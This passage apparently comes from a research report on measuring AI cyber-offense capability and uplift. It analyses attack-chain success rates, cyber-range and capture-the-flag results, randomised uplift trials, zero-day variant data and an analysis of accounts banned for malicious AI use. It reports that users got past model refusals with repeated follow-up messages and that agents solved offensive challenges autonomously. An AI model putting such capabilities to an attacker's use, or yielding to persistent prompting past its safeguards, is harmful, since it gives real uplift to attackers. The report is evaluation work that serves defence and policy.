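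Suppose that an attack chain has n steps, that a model completes each with probability p, and that the outcome of one step tells us nothing about the others. If a single failure ends the attack, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is

P = pⁿ

In a 32-step chain such as The Last Ones, a model that is 95% reliable at each step would complete the chain about 19% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable would complete it about 72% of the time. A small set of single-step tests could easily miss this difference of four percentage points, which nearly quadruples the success rate.

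Retries change the result just as much. If a model can attempt each step up to r times, and each attempt has the same chance of working, the probability of eventually completing a step rises to

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

| Reliability per attempt | One attempt per step | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

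The table gives the chance of completing all 32 steps. A model with 80% reliability and three attempts per step does better than one with 99% reliability and a single attempt. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a model's reliability at each technique alone whether it will almost always fail or usually succeed. They also need to know how many times it can retry each step, which depends on the defenders and the budget.

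Real steps are not independent either. If a model fails because it lacks a skill, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason, so the table overstates the benefit of retries. A clumsy early step may lock an account that the model needs later, and a good one may reveal information that makes several later steps easier. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. Two separate routes with a 19% chance each would give a 35% chance that at least one works, though the chance would be lower if both depend on the same difficult step.

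McFadyen and colleagues found evidence that a model's earlier progress helps it later in the same attempt. Across their benchmarks, splitting a token budget among many separate attempts helped least on tasks where the environment keeps the effects of the model's earlier actions. Their evidence comes mainly from software and mathematics, but a cyber range also keeps these effects.

The results from The Last Ones hint that some steps are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten runs. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, that average would imply a reliability of about 95.3% per step, and the model would finish about 22% of its runs. It would then have about a 9% chance of finishing none of ten, so the evidence is weak. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, fits the same pattern, because it kept pace with Opus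 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

The comparison between those two models is also some of the best evidence that models with equal skills can get different results on an attack chain. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, but both models ranked lower on the range than on the narrow tasks.

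Irregular provides a similar comparison between two generations of OpenAI's models, using 22 single challenges and the ten scenarios of CyScenarioBench.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios | 27% | 59% |

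GPT-5.6 Sol did well on two of the three single skills but completed only about a quarter of its scenario attempts. GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores on the same two skills and still failed 41% of its scenario attempts. Its scenario success rate was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two models had nearly the same score for evading detection, so better evasion is unlikely to explain the improvement.

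Part of the explanation may be that progress is hard to see when scores are near 100%. In a chain of 32 independent steps, overall success would rise from 27% to 59% if reliability per step rose from about 96.0% to 98.4%, and 22 challenges are too few to detect such a small change. Another part may be better planning and recovery from errors, which the single challenges hardly test. Irregular's averages are not enough to separate the two explanations.

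### What follows for tests built on single lineages

A test suite built on one lineage might begin with simple password guessing and continue through the techniques that developed from it. A model that passed every task in the suite would have mastered only one part of an attack. To estimate its chance of completing an attack chain, evaluators would also need to know how reliable it is in several other lineages, how well it recovers from failures, and how well it recognises which techniques fit together. Multiplying the scores from separate lineages would overestimate that chance for a model that loses track of its plan and underestimate it for one that retries intelligently.

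A model's failure at a step would be informative only when the model cannot avoid that step. In a range with a planted path, the designers know which techniques the path requires, so they could use a lineage to predict where a model will stall. The designers of Zero Energy did not know the route in advance, so they would have had to guess which lineages mattered, and a model that was weak in one could have taken a route that didn't need it.

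The Astra models ran experiments during the attack, which raises a harder problem. A lineage records techniques that people have already developed, so if a model can work out a new technique by studying the target, its next capability may be missing from the record. The new technique may still be a small change to an old one, as the proposal predicts. Analysts could check by labelling each technique in the logs of successful runs and looking for known ones that resemble it. AISI's summary of the techniques is too general to settle this, because it mentions only broad fields such as cryptography and operating system internals.

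Tests of single techniques could still help explain why a model stalled in a range. AISI notes that a model's progress through a range does not show whether it stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Evaluators could start the model at the step where it stalled, with everything it needs from the earlier steps. If it succeeds, long-term planning is the more likely problem. If it fails, they could test simpler ancestors of the technique, working backward until they find one it can perform. This use of a lineage is less ambitious than forecasting and requires no assumption about the order in which models learn techniques.

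Forecasting still lacks a measurement of how well models perform pairs of techniques compared with each technique alone. The 425 recurring pairs that Rahman and colleagues found in attack reports would be a more manageable starting point than every possible pair. Building the tests quickly would also matter. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. A suite with many tasks for each lineage might saturate before its developers had finished it, unless they could generate most of the tasks automatically.

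All of these tests measure capability. Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, although it expects a person steering the model could do better than the model did alone.

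## Trials that measure uplift in people

Researchers have run uplift studies in several fields. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 of these studies with the people who ran them. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and biology was the most common subject. Few published trials concern cyberattacks, and the largest of these, from RAND, was out of date before it was published.

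### Uplift as a difference

For a stated group of people, task and baseline, uplift is

U = P(success with AI) − P(success with the baseline)

The baseline is what people would use without the model being tested, such as a search engine or an older model. If 50% of novices complete a task with the model and 35% with a search engine, the uplift for novices on that task is 15 percentage points. Uplift can vary with the group, the task and the baseline, so a model has no single uplift figure.

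The result can also be negative, for instance if a chatbot's bad advice wastes people's time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment's effect can be positive or negative.

Nobody can attempt the same puzzle for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers therefore assign people to the two conditions at random, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. If participants choose their own condition, a difference in results may reflect only who chose AI, rather than any effect of AI.

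### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

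The challenges formed three complete attack chains. AI's effects on finishing a whole chain were mostly statistically insignificant at every skill level. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the trial could have detected only large effects. If all 157 people had attempted the same chain and about half had finished it, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 16 percentage points. If novices made up half the sample, the margin for them would have been about 22 points, which is larger than the researchers' 18-point estimate. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a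 margin of about 31 points under the same assumptions.

The harder chains are even less useful for measuring uplift. When nearly everyone fails, the difference in success rates between people with and without AI is close to zero, whether AI gave no help or took people most of the way. For this reason, several of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend scoring the parts of a task separately.

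RAND's results for individual questions show that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than making them better at every step. Some of the pattern may simply be due to few novices reaching the later questions, which left less room for a difference there.

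Onboarding fits awkwardly into a test organised by technique. A novice who learns to open a terminal and read an error message has gained skills useful for almost every attack, but has not advanced along any particular lineage.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) reports a similar effect in one person. One of the two researchers, a computer science student with no hacking experience, spent almost a year attempting puzzles with an AI system that coordinates security tools. The researchers concluded that the system lowered the barrier to entry by giving a beginner an overview and a structure to follow. They compared the student's results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same puzzles, but sensibly ran no significance test on a single person. The student had about six years of experience operating computer systems, so the study is weak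 evidence about complete beginners.

Among participants in RAND's trial who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they could still be biased despite random assignment because they compare only the people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, the comparison would understate how much it sped up the stronger ones.

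Refusals probably reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker who had an unrestricted model or was better at prompting might have gained more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one competition, 91% of the errors involving safeguards occurred in the chats of people with little experience of AI.

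### The retest with an agent

RAND later gave the same challenges to newer models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands and react to the results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

| | Trial with participants | Retest |
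|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Scaffold | Chatbots | Claude Code |
| Human's role | Carried out the attack, with advice | Gave simple prompts and dealt with processes that hung |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Claude Code solved all of them |

The retest had no participants or control group, so it was a capability evaluation, but it still bears strongly on uplift. If almost no novice can finish a hard chain without AI, and any novice who can install Claude Code can finish it reliably, the uplift on that chain is close to 100 points. However, RAND's researchers ran Claude Code themselves. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installing it daunting, though they expect this barrier to fall quickly.

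In one run, a model found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. This was unplanned and may have made the retest look slightly easier than it was. It is also a small example of recombination, since an attacker can build on someone else's earlier attack if the victim has not fully cleaned it up.

The challenges were the same in both studies, so the techniques needed to solve them were presumably much the same too. A lineage of those techniques would have been the same before and after the jump in performance. RAND changed the model, the scaffold and the amount of work left to the human all at once, so the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

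### Separating the model from the person

Tang and colleagues come closer to separating these causes. They held a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, with 17 new challenges, and gave 41 of the 95 players an AI assistant based on three Claude models. They also tested four autonomous agents that used the same models. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points in roughly four hours of running time, at a cost of about $95. That score would have put it second among the human teams.

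The agent beat most of the teams even though people and agents had the same models, so a better model can't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues attribute it to human players writing poor prompts and leaving out context. The chat records support this. Players most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". They typically ran a suggested command and returned its output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. Many players did little more than pass messages between the assistant and the computer, which an agent can do faster.

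The model still mattered a great deal. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 3.5 cut the best agent's score from 4,900 to 1,100. The scaffold also mattered when the model was strong. General-purpose scaffolds that let the model install tools and type its own commands did much better than two specialised ones that limited it to a fixed set.

So RAND's retest results probably depended on both a stronger model and a scaffold that let it act. But Tang and colleagues' comparison has weaknesses. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the contest had no randomly assigned group without AI, so it can't be used to estimate uplift.

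The players' skills also affected how much the assistant helped them. Of those with little security experience but a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of experience solved at most one challenge. Players reported their own experience, and people who know AI well may have other advantages, but the gap suggests that "novice" is too broad a category for the uplift formula. A trial could find a small uplift among people who have never used a chatbot and a much larger one among the same people after six months of using one.

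An agent makes skill at writing prompts less important. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that a larger token budget improved results in its range tests without requiring any technical sophistication from the operator. An unskilled attacker may therefore be able to pay for more attempts instead of learning to write better prompts.

### Hack The Box's comparison of teams

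The largest comparison of people with and without AI comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training. In November 2025, its NeuroGrid competition gave the same 36 challenges to AI teams and human-only teams. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

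In the headline result, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate. The company calculated this figure by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 2.1 times as high.

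Using ratios instead of differences can even reverse a trend:

| Difficulty | AI teams | Human-only teams | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 23.5 points | 2.2 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 14.2 points | 3.4 |

The ratio rises with difficulty, but the difference, which the uplift formula uses, falls. Hack The Box finds that the AI advantage peaks on medium challenges and recommends giving AI tools to mid-career staff first. That advantage is also measured as a ratio, so the differences might not show the same peak.

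A more serious problem is that teams chose whether to enter the AI or the human-only competition. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an entrant's account, describes the two as separate events, with $50,000 of AI credits for the top three teams in the AI competition. People who build hacking agents for fun probably differ from the average human-only team in skill, commitment and budget. Giving every team the same challenges does not remove such differences, although the company calls the event a controlled comparison.

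It is also unclear what the treatment was. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as working with human oversight, which suggests a partnership. 0ca, which finished fifth, describes the human role as purely supervisory, mostly launching agents and prompting them to continue when they stopped before solving a challenge. But for some challenges, 0ca worked more interactively with a coding assistant. The results therefore mix teams that used AI as a helper with teams that left it to do nearly everything.

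Among the top 5% of each group, the AI teams' advantage fell to 1.69 times. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams. AI teams in this tier were about four times as fast as human-only teams, but SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. This conflicts with the tentative finding from RAND's trial that novices gain the most speed, but neither result is strong enough to cast doubt on the other.

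Hack The Box's report is aimed at heads of security and recommends training staff to work with AI, which is the kind of service the company sells. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the report's numbers less than on RAND's trial, though not to reject them.

The company's next contest shows how strong the selection can be. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The best teams had already adopted AI, so their high rank doesn't show that AI caused it. The median solve also came about 12 hours earlier than in 2024, but the challenges, teams and tools had all changed. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* describes these figures as "directional performance signals" rather than a fixed comparison of skill.

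### How recombination changes the measure

Even a perfect trial of one technique would not show how much that technique contributes to an attack. For example, suppose an attack has three independent steps, and a novice without AI completes them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 (these numbers are invented).

| Steps that AI improves | Calculation | Whole chain succeeds | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
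| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 4.1% | None |
| First two, to 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Last, to 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 40.5% | 36.5 points |
| All three | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 | 45.1% | 41.1 points |

Improving one step raises the success rate of the whole chain by that improvement multiplied by the success probabilities of all the other steps. One extra percentage point on the last step adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points to the whole, while one on the first step adds only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 points, because most attacks that get past the first step fail at the last step.

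The separate uplifts can't simply be added, because they sum to about 37 points while improving all three steps gives 41. The difference arises because improving the early steps helps more once the last step is easier. With the first two techniques unchanged, help with those steps adds half a point while the last step is hard and 4.6 points after it has become easier, about ten times as much.

When the routes are alternatives, the sum is too high instead. Suppose a novice has no chance of success without AI, and AI gives a 50% chance by each of two independent routes. Each route alone provides 50 percentage points of uplift, but both together provide 75 rather than 100, because the attacker needs only one to work.

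RAND's results fit the chain example. AI helped novices with the early questions, but this barely affected whether they completed the harder chains, probably because almost everyone still failed at later steps. The same early help may bring in many new attackers once a tool can handle those later steps, though evaluators could easily have dismissed it as harmless.

For a test suite built on lineages, this means that a technique needs a stated context before anyone can give it an uplift score. Evaluators could measure the effect of context by assigning people at random to four groups, with AI help on the early steps, on the last step, on both or on neither. The extra effect of the combination is then

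(success with both) − (success with early help) − (success with late help) + (success with neither)

In the invented example, this is 45.1 − 4.5 − 40.5 + 4.1, or about 4 points. Measuring such a small effect would be very expensive, because the trial would need roughly 5,000 participants just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the effect. The largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had nearly 5,000. Trials of this design are realistic only where evaluators expect the combination to matter much more than it does here.

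### The baseline problem

Attackers without the newest model still have search engines, public hacking tools and older AI models, many of which already help them join techniques together. Researchers running a trial have to decide which of these the control group may use, and that choice can determine the result. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed limited the control group to basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software.

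Suppose, again with invented numbers, that novices complete an attack 10% of the time with a search engine, 40% with last year's model and 45% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over the search engine and 5 over last year's model. The 5-point figure is relevant to whether releasing the new model increases the threat, and the 35-point figure is relevant to how much AI as a whole has changed it.

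Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. If a company worries only about an uplift of 10 points, five successive models could each give attackers 5 points without raising concern, for a total of 25. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues calls this a "boiling frog" problem. A company can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before the first one.

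Public tools make it especially hard to credit a model with recombining techniques. If a free program already joins two techniques, a model that joins them adds little for an attacker who knows about the program. A control group without that program would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on code written by better programmers, whereas Claude Code can write and run such code on demand. Claude Code should therefore provide the most uplift on combinations for which nobody has published a ready-made tool.

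With a dated record of when public tools first combined each pair of techniques, evaluators could give the control group a realistic set of tools and concentrate on the combinations that still require skill. Building this record would be easier than forecasting, because it only requires knowing what already exists.

People who work without any AI are also becoming hard to find. Of the 29 people in Schachner and Wachter's survey, only 31% had never included AI in their work. The rules of a 2026 Hack The Box contest meant to test human-led skill allow players to use AI to write commands and suggest hypotheses, and exclude only more autonomous uses. Skills are changing too. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) reports that newcomers to one training platform now arrive better prepared than at any time in six years, but returning students improve only about half as fast as they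 did before AI tools became common. A baseline measured in 2023 may therefore overstate or understate the skill of today's novices.

Members of a control group may secretly use AI. If a quarter of them do and benefit as much as the AI group, a true uplift of 20 points will appear as 15. To prevent or detect this, researchers can lend out restricted laptops, block websites, or let participants admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty. These measures work better in a short laboratory study than in one that lasts for weeks, though the longer study is more realistic and gives participants more time to practise.

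Companies may also update their models during a long trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, during planning for a cybersecurity study, a model began refusing more requests after an update. Even if the version is fixed, results soon go out of date. RAND published its trial in May 2026, but Sperisen and colleagues date the capabilities that overturned its practical conclusion to April. In biology, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right.

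A trial with three groups, one using public tools, one using an older model and one using the new model, would answer most of the questions about the baseline at once. But dividing RAND's 157 participants into three groups would leave about 52 people in each and a margin of error of about 19 points. The 5-point difference between the two models in the invented example would be far too small to detect.

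## Records of real attacks

Controlled tests can't show whether real attackers build on earlier attacks, or whether those who use AI attack in new ways. For the first question, Google has published reviews of flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. For the second, the best evidence is Anthropic's analysis of accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity. Both sources cover only detected activity.

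### Variants of earlier flaws

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, has tracked known zero-days since mid-2014. It calls a zero-day a variant if it is closely related to a previously reported flaw. The counts below come from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-the-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), a half-year update (Stone, 2022), and *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (Google, 2023).

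| Period | Zero-days | Variants | Share | Variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | 50% | 4 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | 8 |

The rise from 25% to 41% could easily be due to chance, because with so few cases the margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points. If the rise is real, Google's possible explanations are that attackers are exploiting more variants, software makers are fixing flaws less thoroughly, or defenders have become better at detecting and recognising variants.

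To decide whether a zero-day is a variant, the researchers compare its root cause, the underlying mistake in the code, with those of earlier flaws. A 2020 flaw in a Windows printing component differed from one that attackers had exploited in 2019 only in the type of message that triggered it. Some of the 2020 exploits needed changes to just a line or two of older code.

Two other cases are less clear. Stone doubts that anyone exploited the Firefox flaw on the 2020 list, because nobody had found a way to trigger it without shutting down the process. The Safari flaw resembled one in Microsoft's software because Apple and Microsoft had both built on the same Adobe code more than 20 years earlier, so the two flaws are better described as sharing an ancestor than as one descending from the other. Dropping the Firefox case and treating the Safari flaw as unrelated would lower the 2020 share from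 25% to 17%.

The researchers have also changed their minds about which flaw a variant is related to. Stone's half-year update linked a flaw in Google's Pixel phones to the same bug in another part of Linux, while Google's later review linked it to a 2021 flaw in a graphics driver from the chip designer ARM. The Pixel flaw is a variant in both reviews, so the share stays the same, but the flaw's lineage would change.

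Two of the 17 variants in 2022 were old flaws that had come back. One, in Apple's browser engine, was fixed in 2013, accidentally reintroduced in 2016, and being exploited by attackers by 2022. Many of the others existed because a patch had blocked one way of triggering a flaw but left the underlying mistake in place. Stone estimates that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022. Whether a flaw leads to later variants therefore depends heavily on how well the software maker repairs it, which a history of attackers' methods would not show.

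A resemblance between two flaws also doesn't prove that an attacker worked from the earlier one. Google reports that researchers and attackers increasingly find the same flaw independently, partly because they read the same published research. The best evidence of an attacker working from earlier flaws is a series of four Internet Explorer flaws exploited between December 2018 and January 2020. Google attributed all four exploits to the same attacker, who used the same exploitation method each time.

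The share of new zero-days that are variants of older ones is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because a forecaster has to start from the older flaws and predict which will produce variants. Google counted 69 zero-days in 2021, and attackers exploited variants of seven of them in 2022. A forecast that every 2021 zero-day would produce another in 2022 would have been wrong about 90% of the time, and would still have missed most of the 2022 zero-days.

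A rate of one in ten may still be a valuable warning. It is probably far higher than the rate for an ordinary reported flaw, since researchers publish many thousands of flaws a year and Google counted only 41 zero-days. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 review gives a comparable figure for flaws that nobody exploited, so it is hard to say how much such a forecast would improve on a simple baseline.

### Old methods, new flaws

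The proposal concerns techniques rather than variants, which are related flaws. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) is more relevant because it also covers how attackers exploited each flaw. Stone counted 58 zero-days at the time and found that only two were novel. One involved an unusually sophisticated exploit. The other escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain an attack, using only errors in the program's logic. The remaining 56 followed kinds of mistakes and exploitation methods that researchers had already described in public.

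This suggests that new attacks resemble old ones, but detection probably exaggerates the resemblance because defenders catch familiar attacks more easily. Errors in how a program handles memory look much the same from one decade to the next, so defenders know what to look for, while logic errors are specific to each program and harder to spot. Reviewing the cases detected in 2019, Stone (2020) found them too few and too biased to support firm conclusions.

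Google's later reviews, covering 2023 and 2025, don't give a variant share, so they don't show whether it has changed. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google observed 97 zero-days that year, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025. The 2025 review describes that year's flaws as "known, yet prolific, problems", which suggests that familiar kinds of mistakes remain common.

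Google has also revised its older counts. The total for 2022 rose from 41 to 62 after Google merged its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it had bought. If the larger list includes the original 41, the variant share for that year could be from 27% to 61%, depending on how many of the other 21 zero-days were variants.

Variants kept appearing after 2022. Microsoft patched a flaw in a Windows security warning in November 2023, but the patch was narrow. By December, researchers at the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) had found a criminal group exploiting a new way around the same warning.

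Defenders can also close off a whole line of attack. Use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, were the most common kind of zero-day in 2021, accounting for 17 of the 58. Google then added a protection against such flaws to its Chrome browser. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that attackers exploited no use-after-free flaws in Chrome in 2023, for the first time since Google began seeing Chrome zero-days. A forecast based on past attacks on Chrome would have predicted that such attacks would continue.

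The technique survived elsewhere, though. Charrier and colleagues found that memory errors, particularly use-after-free flaws and out-of-bounds writes, still made up about 35% of the zero-days in 2025. A lineage would need to record where a technique came from and which targets it still works against.

Some of the attacks combined old and new flaws. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access device that used three flaws in sequence. SonicWall had patched two of them months earlier, and the third was a zero-day. A remote attacker needed the two older flaws to get far enough into the device to use the new one. An evaluator who tested a model only on the new flaw might have judged that flaw nearly harmless.

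In another case, attackers planted code on two Mongolian government websites in November 2023 to steal login cookies from visitors' iPhones. Google's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* traces the cookie-stealing program to a suspected Russian espionage campaign in 2021. The exploit that delivered it targeted a newer flaw, which Stone and colleagues also list in an attack in Egypt by a customer of the spyware company Intellexa. The Mongolian attack therefore drew on at least two sources, one apparently shared with the commercial spyware trade.

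### How long old exploits stay in use

Attackers also keep using old exploits unchanged. *No Spring Chicken* (Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues, 2022) studied 17,720 samples of malware for internet-connected devices, dated 2015 to 2020, and found 63 exploits aimed at 68 vulnerabilities in products from 49 manufacturers. On average, an exploit stayed in use for 23 months, and malware authors rarely abandoned one. The vulnerabilities were up to 12 years old.

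The first malware to exploit a vulnerability often appeared long after the vulnerability was published. The average delay was 29 months, though a few very old vulnerabilities raise this figure. Ordering vulnerabilities by publication date could therefore give a very different sequence from the one in which attackers began using them.

The average of 23 months is probably too low, because most of the exploits were still in use when the study ended. The finding that attackers rarely abandon exploits is more doubtful. Al Alsadi and colleagues identified the exploits in samples collected from September 2018 onwards, then searched for the same ones in older samples that Cozzi's team had collected. They would therefore have missed any exploit that attackers had dropped before September 2018.

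The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. It includes 2,821 scripts and other small files, only one of which contained exploits. Many of the 14,899 programs are near-copies of one another, so the researchers sorted the newer ones into groups and examined one program from each by hand. They checked two more programs in each of five groups and found the same exploits, which supports examining only one per group.

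According to Al Alsadi and colleagues, malware for these devices began by guessing passwords and later added dozens of exploits for particular products. The number of targeted vulnerabilities has doubled every year since 2017. This would be rapid growth in a lineage of exploits, but in a lineage of techniques it might be a single step, from guessing passwords to exploiting known flaws over the web, followed by years of repetition with different targets. A forecaster could therefore get dozens of data points from this history or almost none, depending on whether the lineage tracks exploits or techniques.

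Other software shows a different pattern. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 22,000 breaches in its 2026 edition. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) describes the study's analysis of a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The chance that attackers exploit a listed vulnerability again falls by about half after 30 days, again after 90 days, and again after about nine months. After a year, it is roughly the same as for a vulnerability that nobody has ever exploited.

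The two findings probably differ because owners rarely update routers and cameras, so old exploits keep working on them. Al Alsadi and colleagues also measured whether an exploit remained in malware code, and leaving one there takes the malware author no effort, while Verizon measured new exploitation. Evaluators can't reliably judge an exploit's danger from its age unless they also know how quickly its targets receive patches.

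### What banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's study is the most detailed public record of how attackers use AI. Guru and colleagues took 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched the activity in each to ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. The count of 482 evidently includes sub-techniques, because ATT&CK has far fewer main techniques for company networks.

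Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this shift subtle, but it is consistent with attackers starting to rely on AI in the later stages of attacks.

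The study cannot show whether attackers invented new techniques, because the researchers described everything in ATT&CK's terms. A new technique would have been recorded under the closest existing entry or left out of the data. All 13,873 observations fit the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that attackers invented nothing new.

In its report, Verizon tried to measure how familiar the techniques were, using an earlier version of the same data that covered 793 attackers. According to Munera, the typical attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. For each technique, Verizon counted the malicious programs in MITRE's records that already used it. The median was 55 programs, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Verizon concludes that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to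 detect".

The web summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives 15 as the total number of techniques that AI now supports, but 15 appears to be the median per attacker. The total across all attackers was 482 in the later version of the data.

Verizon's measure is good evidence that attackers mostly ask AI for help with common techniques. It is weaker evidence of how they carry out those techniques, because an ingenious new way of hiding a file would count as the familiar technique of hiding files. The measure may also make some ordinary techniques look rare, since it counts only malware, and people carry out some parts of an attack without it. We also can't estimate uplift from the data, because there was no comparison group of attackers without AI. An attacker who uses AI only for common techniques may still be doing things that were previously too difficult.

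Both analyses treat techniques one at a time, so they can't show whether attackers combined them in new ways. Anthropic could use the data it already has to check this, by listing the pairs of techniques that occur in each account and comparing them with the 425 recurring pairs that Rahman and colleagues found in older attack reports. If AI-assisted attackers were mostly repeating known combinations, those same pairs should make up most of the list. A large number of new pairs would suggest that AI has changed attacks most in how techniques are combined, although some new pairs would appear anyway because the two datasets come from such different sources.

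### Breadth, risk and orchestration

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to a user who built a dangerous tool without any clear intent to use it. The score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

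The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. With this many accounts, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers acknowledge a plausible alternative, which is that Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers. That would raise the share even if attackers had not changed.

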